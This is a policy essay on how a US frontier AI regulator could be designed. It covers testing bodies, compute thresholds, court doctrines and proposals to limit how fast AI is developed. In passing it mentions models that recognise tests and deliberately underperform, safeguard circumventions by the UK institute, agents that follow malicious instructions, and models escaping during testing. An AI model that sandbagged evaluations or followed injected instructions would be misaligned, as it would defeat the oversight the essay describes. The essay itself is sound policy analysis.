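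Critics often object that governments can't hire enough testers to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted this danger in a proposal that required government testing before release but let developers go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Under such a rule, a shortage of testers could let developers release models before testing is finished. But the institute argued that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing.

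A rough calculation suggests that a federal agency could test advanced AI models with a small staff. Suppose five developers each submit ten models or major updates a year, and testing each one takes six people four weeks. That comes to 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time evaluators. The number would rise if every internal version needed a test, but it would still be small for a federal agency. Hiring a few dozen people with the necessary skill would be much harder than funding their salaries.

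Governments and private verifiers could also divide the work. Government testers are better placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, because that judgment may rely on secret information. A private verifier may be just as good at judging whether a company has a working chain of command for stopping a test.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who chooses and pays | Access | When officials hear of a serious danger |
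| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | The developer | No outside checker | – | 15 days for most critical incidents, 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private verifier, for the largest developers | The developer hires the verifier | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Within 72 hours of the verifier's conclusion |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluator | The developer may pay | – | Within 72 hours of the end of the assessment |
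| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Government | Evaluators work inside the company | Directly from the government's own staff |

### What CAISI and the UK institute can do now

The UK AI Security Institute is the stronger of the two best-known public testing bodies. It had a budget of about £66 million in the 2025–26 financial year and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined. It recruited many of its researchers from AI companies and universities by paying well above normal civil service rates.

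CAISI, the American body, is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, and it has had a few dozen staff at most. It has still done useful work. In 2025, it found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on one of them were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission for these tests because the company had published the models' weights.

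Both bodies need developers' permission to examine closed models. Companies are probably more candid as a result, since neither body can fine them, but an evaluator who publishes something embarrassing could lose access to the next model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes CAISI as repeatedly sidelined and short of resources, and notes that, as of July 2026, Chris Fall and the safety researcher Paul Christiano had recently left. A body this small can lose much of its expertise when two people resign.

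CAISI still lacks a statute of its own. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Where to put the regulator and how to pay for it

The three main bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, and a 2024 bill also proposed an AI safety office there. Commerce already has CAISI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the department's main job is to help American business. A Commerce Secretary who wanted more AI exports would find it awkward to announce that the best American model was dangerous. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over a similar conflict, since the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

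Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would instead put testing in the Energy Department, in a secure programme that includes deliberate attacks on models (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they already have powerful computers, secure buildings and thousands of people with security clearances. Getting a clearance can take many months, a serious delay for an office that needs to test models due out within months. But weapons laboratories are secretive, so people outside government would learn less about what the testers found.

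The July FRONTIER Act created its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary would name the Under Secretary, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and read the incident reports. Most of the rules would be due within 180 days. The bill didn't mention CAISI, authorise any money or give the office special hiring powers. It let the office charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

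The earlier Great American AI Act was better on this point. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft would have formally established CAISI and put a director in charge. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that CAISI would have licensed the verifiers. The draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let the center pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, which tops out just below $200,000. If each expert cost $500,000 a year including overheads, 100 of them would use half the money and leave the rest for computing. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law, and it could cut the amount in any year when the regulator had angered someone powerful. Fees that covered the office's whole budget would protect it better.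 Fees already fund most of the nuclear commission's budget.

The office would also need the power to get documents. The July bill doesn't give it subpoena power, which matters most for smaller developers, because they have no verifier whose report and supporting materials the office could request. If a smaller developer reported a loss of control but left out the logs, the office could do little except ask for them. Congress could let the office demand records and go to court if a company refused, as many federal regulators already can.

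### Appointing the regulator, and firing it

Trahan's November revision replaces the secretary's appointee with an office whose head, like other under secretaries of Commerce, needs Senate confirmation. Senators could question the nominee in public about ties to AI companies, and a confirmed official usually has more standing in an argument with a cabinet secretary. But confirmation often takes about six months. If the 180-day deadlines stayed the same, the rules could be due before the person responsible for them had started, although an acting official could begin the work.

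If Congress creates an AI regulator that writes and enforces rules, it should assume that the president could fire the regulator's head at any time, even one confirmed by the Senate. For most of a century, Congress could limit the president's power to fire agency officials. It let presidents dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, for example, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025, Trump fired one of the commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming any of those grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ended removal protections of this kind for agency officials in June 2026. It had indicated in 2025 that it saw the Federal Reserve as a special case, but the AI regulator would be much more like the trade commission.

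This weakens the case for an independent AI commission, but some designs would still depend less on the president than others. Senate confirmation becomes somewhat more valuable, because a president who fires the regulator must eventually get a successor confirmed or rely on acting officials, whose time in the job is limited by law. A statute can also require the regulator to publish its reasons and to send serious findings to Congress and the White House at the same time, so that others would see an unwelcome report before the president could fire its author.

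Congress can also assign oversight to people the president can't fire. FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. Only Congress can remove that office's head, who serves a 15-year term. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove can't carry out the law, so the office could audit the regulator but not do its job.

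State attorneys general are another safeguard in FRONTIER. They could choose to receive the verifiers' reports and sue developers for penalties. But a federal suit over the same violations would block or pause the state's case, so a US attorney general who wanted to protect a company could bring a weak case and settle it for a small penalty. Letting the states continue their cases, or letting a judge reject an overly lenient settlement, would close this loophole.

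### Near misses and accidents

In US aviation, one agency collects reports of mistakes and another penalizes violations. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA first tried to run the system itself, then brought in NASA because pilots didn't trust their regulator with reports of their own mistakes.

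The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. It can compel evidence but doesn't write aviation rules or fine anyone, so it is free to blame the regulator, the FAA, and sometimes does. Litigants also can't use the board's conclusions about cause as evidence in a suit for damages, which lets investigators concentrate on what happened.

FRONTIER gives most of this work to one office. The under secretary would receive incident reports, write the rules and license verifiers, while the attorney general would sue for penalties. An engineer who had nearly let a model escape would have little reason to report it. Congress could have CAISI collect reports of near misses but give it no power to punish, and create a separate board to investigate serious incidents. That board would have a basis in statute and subpoena power, both of which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked.

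The comparison with aviation is limited because removing a pilot's name hides the pilot among thousands of others, while anyone in the AI industry could probably identify one of five companies from a few technical details. Any protection from penalties should therefore cover the individual who reports, but not excuse a company that failed to report a serious incident.

A president could still interfere with a permanent board. Trump fired Alvin Brown, the vice chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, in May 2025. The board kept investigating accidents because it still had its duties, its other members and its staff.

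### Employees as a source of information

Inspectors and verifiers see what they ask to see, and an employee may know what they should ask for. An employee may also be the only person willing to say that a risk report omitted the worst test result. Employees matter most when developers report on themselves, but they would also help a government evaluator who was new to the company and didn't know where to look.

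Employees who speak up risk a great deal. In 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the public reaction. But a worker at another developer may still have most of their savings in its shares, and may find that no other employer in the field wants to hire a whistleblower.

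The Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes, but the July FRONTIER Act dropped them. The newer bill would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident through a confidential channel, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says whistleblowers would have no avenue to report violations. But the channel doesn't cover other violations, and nothing in the bill would stop a company from firing an employee who used it. The under secretary would also have to review every incident report from a developer, but only "may" review one from the public.

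Other laws offer better models. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has banned retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Securities and Exchange Commission pay people 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion this way. Rewards would be less useful for AI safety, because the best warnings come before a company has done anything it can be fined for. Job protection matters more, and it should cover contractors and engineers outside the safety team, whom California's law mostly leaves out. Congress could restore the June protections, override confidentiality agreements that stop people from talking to the regulator, and require the under secretary to read what they send.

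## How can a law keep up with the technology and survive in court?

Any AI regulator will have to apply its statute to models that didn't exist when the legislature wrote it. If the wording is precise, developers know exactly what to do, but the law can miss something nobody expected, as California's definition of a safety incident missed the attack on Hugging Face. Vague wording can cover the unexpected case, but the regulator may then have to convince a judge that the legislature meant to cover it, and companies with good lawyers have more chances to argue for a lenient reading.

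Drafters can get some of the benefits of both in several ways. Each leaves part of the decision to somebody else or to a later date, so it can fail if nobody makes that decision or a court objects.

### Broad principles and codes of practice

US law has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938. The ban doesn't mention any technology, so the Federal Trade Commission has applied it to television advertising, websites and now AI. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) cites this as an old statute that an agency can apply to new problems, but warns that companies will dispute what the words mean. The commission lost such a dispute in 2018. It had ordered LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a "reasonable" data security programme, and an appeals court threw out the order because it didn't say what the company had to do. An AI regulator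 that ordered a developer to contain its agents "reasonably" could lose for the same reason.

A code of practice, like the one for the EU's AI Act, can supply the detail that a law leaves out, and experts can revise the code without amending the law. British workplace safety law has relied on such codes since 1974. If an employer does not follow an official code, a criminal court will presume that the employer broke the law unless the employer shows it complied in some other way.

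Codes can also be late, and the companies they cover often help to write them. The EU's code was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explained began to apply. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and campaign groups complained that this gave developers too much influence. Some influence is hard to avoid, because developers know their models best. That influence is less worrying if a public body can reject the finished code, as the European Commission could.

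### Thresholds, triggers and expiry dates

A legislature can also set a number and let officials change it. US banks, for example, must report large cash transactions. The Treasury could raise the reporting threshold by regulation, but it left the figure at $10,000 for more than fifty years after 1972, while inflation reduced its value. By 2023 banks were filing about 20 million reports a year. The power to adjust the threshold made little difference because the Treasury didn't have to use it.

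The merger notification law avoids this problem with a formula. Under a 2000 amendment, its main threshold follows the size of the economy, and it had risen from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025. That works because the government already measures the economy, but it publishes no official figure for progress in AI that a similar formula could use.

A law can also make duties start when a model shows a stated capability. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" triggers for public bodies that use AI. If a certain capability or pattern of incidents appears, independent review, tighter access or suspension follows automatically. AI companies already do something similar. Bengio and colleagues report that several added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological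 weapons.

A statute should probably copy that standard. If the duty starts only when a test proves danger, a developer benefits from running a weak test. But if any doubt is enough to start the duty, it may apply to every frontier model. A trigger based on test results also fails if the model recognises the test and performs below its ability.

Review clauses require someone to revisit the law. Mintz's *Charting the Future of AI Governance* (2025) notes that SB 53 requires annual recommendations for updating it. The first are due by January 2027, but California's legislature can ignore them. A sunset clause is harder to ignore because the law expires unless legislators renew it, but they may let a useful law expire by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about hacking, lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 during a budget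 dispute, despite support from both parties. For AI safety duties, it would be safer to require a review but keep the duties in force until Congress replaces them.

Regulators can also learn from a sandbox, in which a company tests a product under supervision while some rules are relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016 and accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied in the first round. In 2025, Senator Cruz proposed an AI sandbox with two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total, which is long for an experiment. Sandboxes also suit frontier models less well than financial products, because a bank can limit its losses by testing a new loan on a few hundred customers, while a model that escapes during a test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

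### What 10^26 operations measures

Frontier AI laws most often use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover. California's threshold counts "integer or floating-point operations", according to the law firm ZwillGen. These are the individual calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers do during training.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, so 30,000 of them would take a little over three months. At $2 an hour for each chip, the computation would cost about $140 million.

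President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so the order applied mainly to the next generation. No experiment had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26, but computation is still a useful measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, and models trained with more have generally been more capable. The threshold also leaves out nearly all universities and small companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that computing power is detectable and quantifiable and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. Officials can therefore compare a developer's figures with the chips it bought or rented.

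### How a model below the line can match one above it

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The plausible range was wide, from about five months to fourteen. If the trend continued, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would later take far fewer:

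| Time since the first model | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

On the middle estimate, after three years a developer could match the original model using less than half of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. An automatic formula would also be risky, because the fastest and slowest estimates differ by a factor of about 25 after three years.

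The computation a model uses when it runs widens the gap. Bengio and colleagues found that recent improvements had increasingly come after the initial training, partly by letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so a direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens first, it uses about 100 times as much computation, none of which counts towards a training threshold.

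The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much difference these methods can make. In January 2025 its R1 system roughly matched o1, one of OpenAI's leading models, on several mathematics and programming tests. By the rule of thumb above, R1's base model took only about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which put R1 well below both the US and EU thresholds.

Compute thresholds can still identify frontier developers, because the developers with the newest capabilities have generally also used the most computation. They are much worse at identifying companies that reach the same capabilities a year or two later. That may not matter for a law about new and poorly understood risks, but it matters a lot for a fixed danger such as help with a biological weapon, which is just as dangerous when it comes from a cheaper model.

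Lawmakers can close part of the gap by counting more of the computation behind a model. California's law already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. A statute could also count the computation that a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one. The computation used to run a model after its release is harder to include because it depends on customers and changes daily.

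### Revenue, spending and tested capability

Revenue is easier to check than computation because accountants already audit it. A California Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million to the bill that became SB 53, to avoid burdening start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. But revenue mostly shows who can afford to comply, and a test based on revenue alone, like the one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, misses a well-funded company with no products. A test that counts spending on AI development, which the FRONTIER Act uses along with revenue for its higher tiers, would catch that company. But as training gets cheaper, a spending threshold has the same problem as a compute threshold.

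Tested capability is closest to what lawmakers care about. But nobody knows whether a model meets a capability threshold until somebody tests it, so the law needs another rule to decide who must run the tests. The California committee's amendments had developers set capability thresholds themselves and disclose when a model exceeded them. This is flexible, but a developer could choose a threshold that its models were unlikely to reach.

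Computation or spending could instead determine which developers must test their models, and the test results could determine which of them have heavier duties. That fits Xavier's argument that rules tied only to training scale are likely to be incomplete. As a useful backstop, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk even if its training took fewer operations than the Act's threshold of 10^25, and the Commission's scientific panel can alert it to models that may qualify.

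### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years, American courts usually accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. This was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 case. LawAI gives the example of a law on "small electric motors". A court thought it was unclear whether motors of one to three horsepower were small, so it accepted the Energy Department's view that they were.

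Since the U.S. Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must decide the best reading of a law themselves instead of deferring to an agency's, although they can still find the agency's expertise persuasive. Federal law expressly made some fishing boats pay for observers on board but was silent about Atlantic herring boats, and an agency wanted them to pay up to $710 a day. The Court didn't decide whether the agency's rule was lawful. A frontier AI law could easily leave a similar gap. If it required only the largest developers to pay for a verifier, a regulator that later extended the duty to smaller ones would probably face the herring fishermen's argument that the law didn't authorize this.

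Congress can reduce this risk by stating explicitly that the agency may define a term. The opinion cites examples such as a nuclear safety law that refers to any "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". LawAI recommended a similar approach before the ruling, suggesting that Congress could give the Commerce Department discretion to define "frontier model". A judge would then review whether the department had stayed within its authority and given good reasons, rather than choose a definition for it. *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, argues that less explicit wording may also be enough. Explicit wording is still safer, and it takes only a few words.

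### Powers of great economic importance

Under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear permission from Congress for their most significant decisions. The doctrine is a way of deciding how much power a statute gives, so Congress can satisfy it by being explicit. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* overstates the danger to Congress when it compares the doctrine to a shark waiting to obstruct "any congressional or administrative action" on AI. *Constitutional Collision*, by the law firm MBHB, lists a major questions inquiry among the obstacles for a federal AI framework, but a well-drafted statute could remove most of that obstacle.

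The U.S. Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, shows why a statute should spell out the powers it grants. The government had claimed unlimited power to impose tariffs based on the words "regulate" and "importation", which were 16 words apart in a statute that never mentioned tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that when Congress had delegated tariff powers before, it had done so explicitly and with strict limits. A statute that merely let the Commerce Department "regulate frontier models" would invite the same objection if the department used it to ban a model's release.

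Only three of the nine justices in the tariff case relied on the major questions doctrine, and three others reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it seemed to. Loose drafting is probably still risky, because the government lost under both approaches. The three justices who relied on the doctrine also saw no exception to it for emergency statutes, which is relevant to any power to halt an AI model.

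The safest wording names the most drastic action the regulator may take and limits it. The FRONTIER Act does this fairly well by listing development, release and internal use as activities the secretary can suspend, and by setting time limits. Wording that fails in court can be expensive. Levin notes that the government had collected more than $200 billion in tariffs before it lost in court and had to organise refunds. Compensating a developer for a year of lost sales would be harder.

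### How much Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that lets an agency write rules must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this nondelegation rule only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is encouraging for supporters of an AI law that regulators can adjust. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to subsidise an "evolving level" of telecommunications services as technology advanced. Opponents said this let the commission subsidise whatever it liked. Six justices disagreed, because the services still had to be essential, widely used and affordable. But the Court also repeated that an agency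 needs more guidance when its decisions affect the whole economy, and developers could argue that frontier AI rules have that effect. An AI statute should therefore state its purpose, the evidence the regulator must consider and the limits of the regulator's power.

The three dissenters wanted Congress to set a rate or a cap when it lets an agency impose a tax. They didn't apply this to fees that cover the cost of regulating the companies that pay them, so fees charged to developers to fund a regulator would probably survive in court even if the dissenters' view won. The fees would be easier to defend if the statute limited them to the regulator's costs.

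A related rule limits the power a law can give private bodies. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let private parties make recommendations but left the decisions to an agency. The communications commission's private administrator was acceptable because the commission appoints its board, approves its budget and can change its figures. For AI, this means officials should be able to revise an industry code and overrule a verifier. A law that automatically made an industry body's standards binding would be much riskier.

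### Free speech and forced disclosure

A law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the outcome depends heavily on which test a judge applies. Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under an intermediate test for commercial speech, a law must directly serve a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial settings, and most of those requirements are lawful if they aren't unduly burdensome.

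The first major AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law. In a passage that Reason (2026) quotes, the court reasoned that the summaries would help people decide whether to use a model, so they were probably commercial speech. But Bernal used the intermediate test, and said there was a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

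A 9 November climate ruling from the same appeals court may be a better guide to safety disclosures. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), California can still make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But the court held that the state probably can't make them report indirect emissions from sources they don't control, or publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The challengers, including the US Chamber of Commerce, had also complained of massive costs, according to Stempel's *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (2026).

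A developer's list of security breaches resembles a report on its emissions, while an assessment of how its models might cause a catastrophe is more like a climate-risk report. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can test its model, but nobody can run an experiment on the future climate. Still, the risk assessments in SB 53 are probably easier to challenge in court than its incident reports.

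Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, connect them to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A statute could require a developer to publish which biological-weapons tests it ran, the scores, and the safeguards it uses, without asking how dangerous the model is to society. The government can judge that for itself from the facts. Sending a report only to officials doesn't necessarily protect a law in court. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online companies assess risks to children in reports that the state could request. Duties to run tests or protect a model's weights are legally safer because they mostly regulate what a company does.

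### How the EU changes a threshold

The European Commission can use a delegated act to amend a law without the full legislative procedure, but only its "non-essential" elements, as Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) explains. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, objects. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

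Under the AI Act, the Commission must use delegated acts to update the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

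Implementing acts set out how to apply the law in the same way everywhere, but they can't amend it. A committee of officials from the member states votes on many of the drafts. The Commission used an implementing act for its 2026 rules on evaluators' access to models. The EU's courts decide what counts as a detail and what counts as an essential choice. In 2012, the Court of Justice annulled rules on patrolling sea borders because they gave guards powers, such as seizing ships, that the EU's legislators should have decided on themselves.

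Congress can't copy the part of this system that makes rules quick to reverse, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber can't cancel an executive decision by itself. Congress can overturn an agency's rule by a simple majority in both chambers, but the president can veto that resolution and will usually want to protect the administration's own rule. If the resolution becomes law, the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule without a new statute. So if Congress overturned an unpopular reduction in a compute threshold, the agency could find it hard to lower the threshold again for years.

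### Precise powers and adjustable numbers

Congress doesn't have to be equally precise about everything. Courts mostly want to know what the agency may do, why, and within what limits. The facts that change fastest are measurements, such as how much computation a dangerous model needs. A statute can therefore be strict about powers and leave the numbers to the regulator. A clause on the compute threshold might say:

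1. A covered model is one whose training used more than 10^26 operations, or another amount that the Secretary sets by regulation. The Secretary may also define how developers count operations.
2. The Secretary may change the amount only after finding, on published evidence, that the new amount better identifies models that could materially contribute to a catastrophic risk.
3. The amount must stay between 10^24 and 10^28, and no single change may be more than tenfold.
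4. The Secretary must review the amount every year. A change takes effect 60 days after the Secretary sends it to Congress with reasons.
5. The Secretary may not use this section to create new duties or to require approval before release.

Suppose the Secretary lowers the amount to 10^25, and a developer whose model used 4 × 10^25 sues. An argument based on *Loper Bright* would be weak, because the clause explicitly lets the Secretary set the number, but the Secretary's evidence would still have to support the change. The power to define how developers count computation is just as important. Without it, a judge would have to decide whether the total includes computation spent on generating training data.

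The developer might argue that a tenfold cut raises a major question because it brings many more companies under the law. But Congress would have explicitly granted this power and set its limit. The last paragraph of the clause also stops a future Secretary from turning the power to change a number into a licensing system.

A nondelegation challenge would probably fail too, mainly because of the required finding. The numerical limits help less than they seem to, because the upper limit is ten thousand times the lower one. The Court said in *Consumers' Research* that a numerical limit can still leave an agency with almost boundless power.

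The First Amendment is the hardest of the four tests to satisfy in advance. The threshold clause doesn't itself require anyone to publish anything, but a newly covered developer would have to make the disclosures required elsewhere in the statute. Under the intermediate test, a judge would ask whether the government needed those disclosures from smaller companies, and the Secretary's evidence should help answer that question. If the statute demanded essays on disputed risks, however, it would fail the test no matter how the threshold clause was written.

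Regulatory capture is a risk under this clause too, because developers would lobby at every annual review. Under a vaguer law, they could privately press officials to read "frontier model" narrowly. Under this clause, they would at least have to get a published number changed, and their competitors and critics could see the evidence for the change.

Rulemaking would be the slowest part. If a change took 18 months and the computation needed for a given capability halved every eight months, the right computation threshold would fall nearly fivefold between the first draft and the final rule. The Secretary would need to set the threshold for the technology likely to exist when the rule took effect. Congress could also let the Secretary designate individual models below the threshold in the meantime, as the European Commission can.

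## Can a law limit how fast AI is developed?

Even if officials can change a threshold every year, the law still lags behind the technology. Some people therefore want a pace limit, a legal limit on how fast developers can make their models more capable or on the resources they use to do it. Their main reason is that AI systems are doing more of the work of designing their successors.

Safety checks before release rely on new models taking a while to arrive. Suppose a developer needs six months to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the one after it. The next three models would take three months, six weeks and about three weeks, so officials with 30 days to test each model would soon fall behind. Development could speed up this way even if the developer released none of the models. Chip shortages and the time experiments take would eventually stop the halving,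 but nobody knows when.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, reviewed the evidence on automated AI research. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and in a simple forecast, METR predicts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is less clear whether automation is already making models improve faster. Anthropic's tests show a faster trend since its Mythos model, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Amodei (2026) nevertheless says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation.

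### From a petition to a cap

The most sweeping proposals would ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the call by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently. According to MeriTalk, it would also pause advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules.

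"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to slow automated AI development on purpose. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the statement asks governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. Willison (2026) gives the number of signatories as 1,324, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Its limited request probably explains much of this support, but it also drew criticism from Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. He said the statement was "softpedaling" the danger.

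The signatories turned to the government because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman said after the Hugging Face incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But competitors that agree among themselves to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so a statute could help even companies that want to slow down.

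In August, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, responded to the statement with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would monitor AI development without limiting it. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, the government's testing center, CAISI, would track how well AI systems conduct AI research and test for this ability before a model's deployment. Federal evaluators could also request internal figures from companies that have testing agreements with the government, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Because evaluators could only request these figures, a company could probably decline to share them.

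The SAFE AI Act draft is the first of the main federal bills to allow a limit on how fast AI is developed. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop those models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The clause sets no number, so the limit would depend on what CAISI chose.

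A more specific proposal is California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a sponsor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that it would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says that it targets five companies. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power these companies could use for research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also require them to wait before using a new model to automate that research. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank.

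California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require the companies it covers to report every month how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, doing research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits from July 2027, but only after making findings and considering less burdensome options. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that another new California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium.

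Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary waiting period of 14 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for a law. The company also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't seem to expect the delay to cost much.

### What officials would measure

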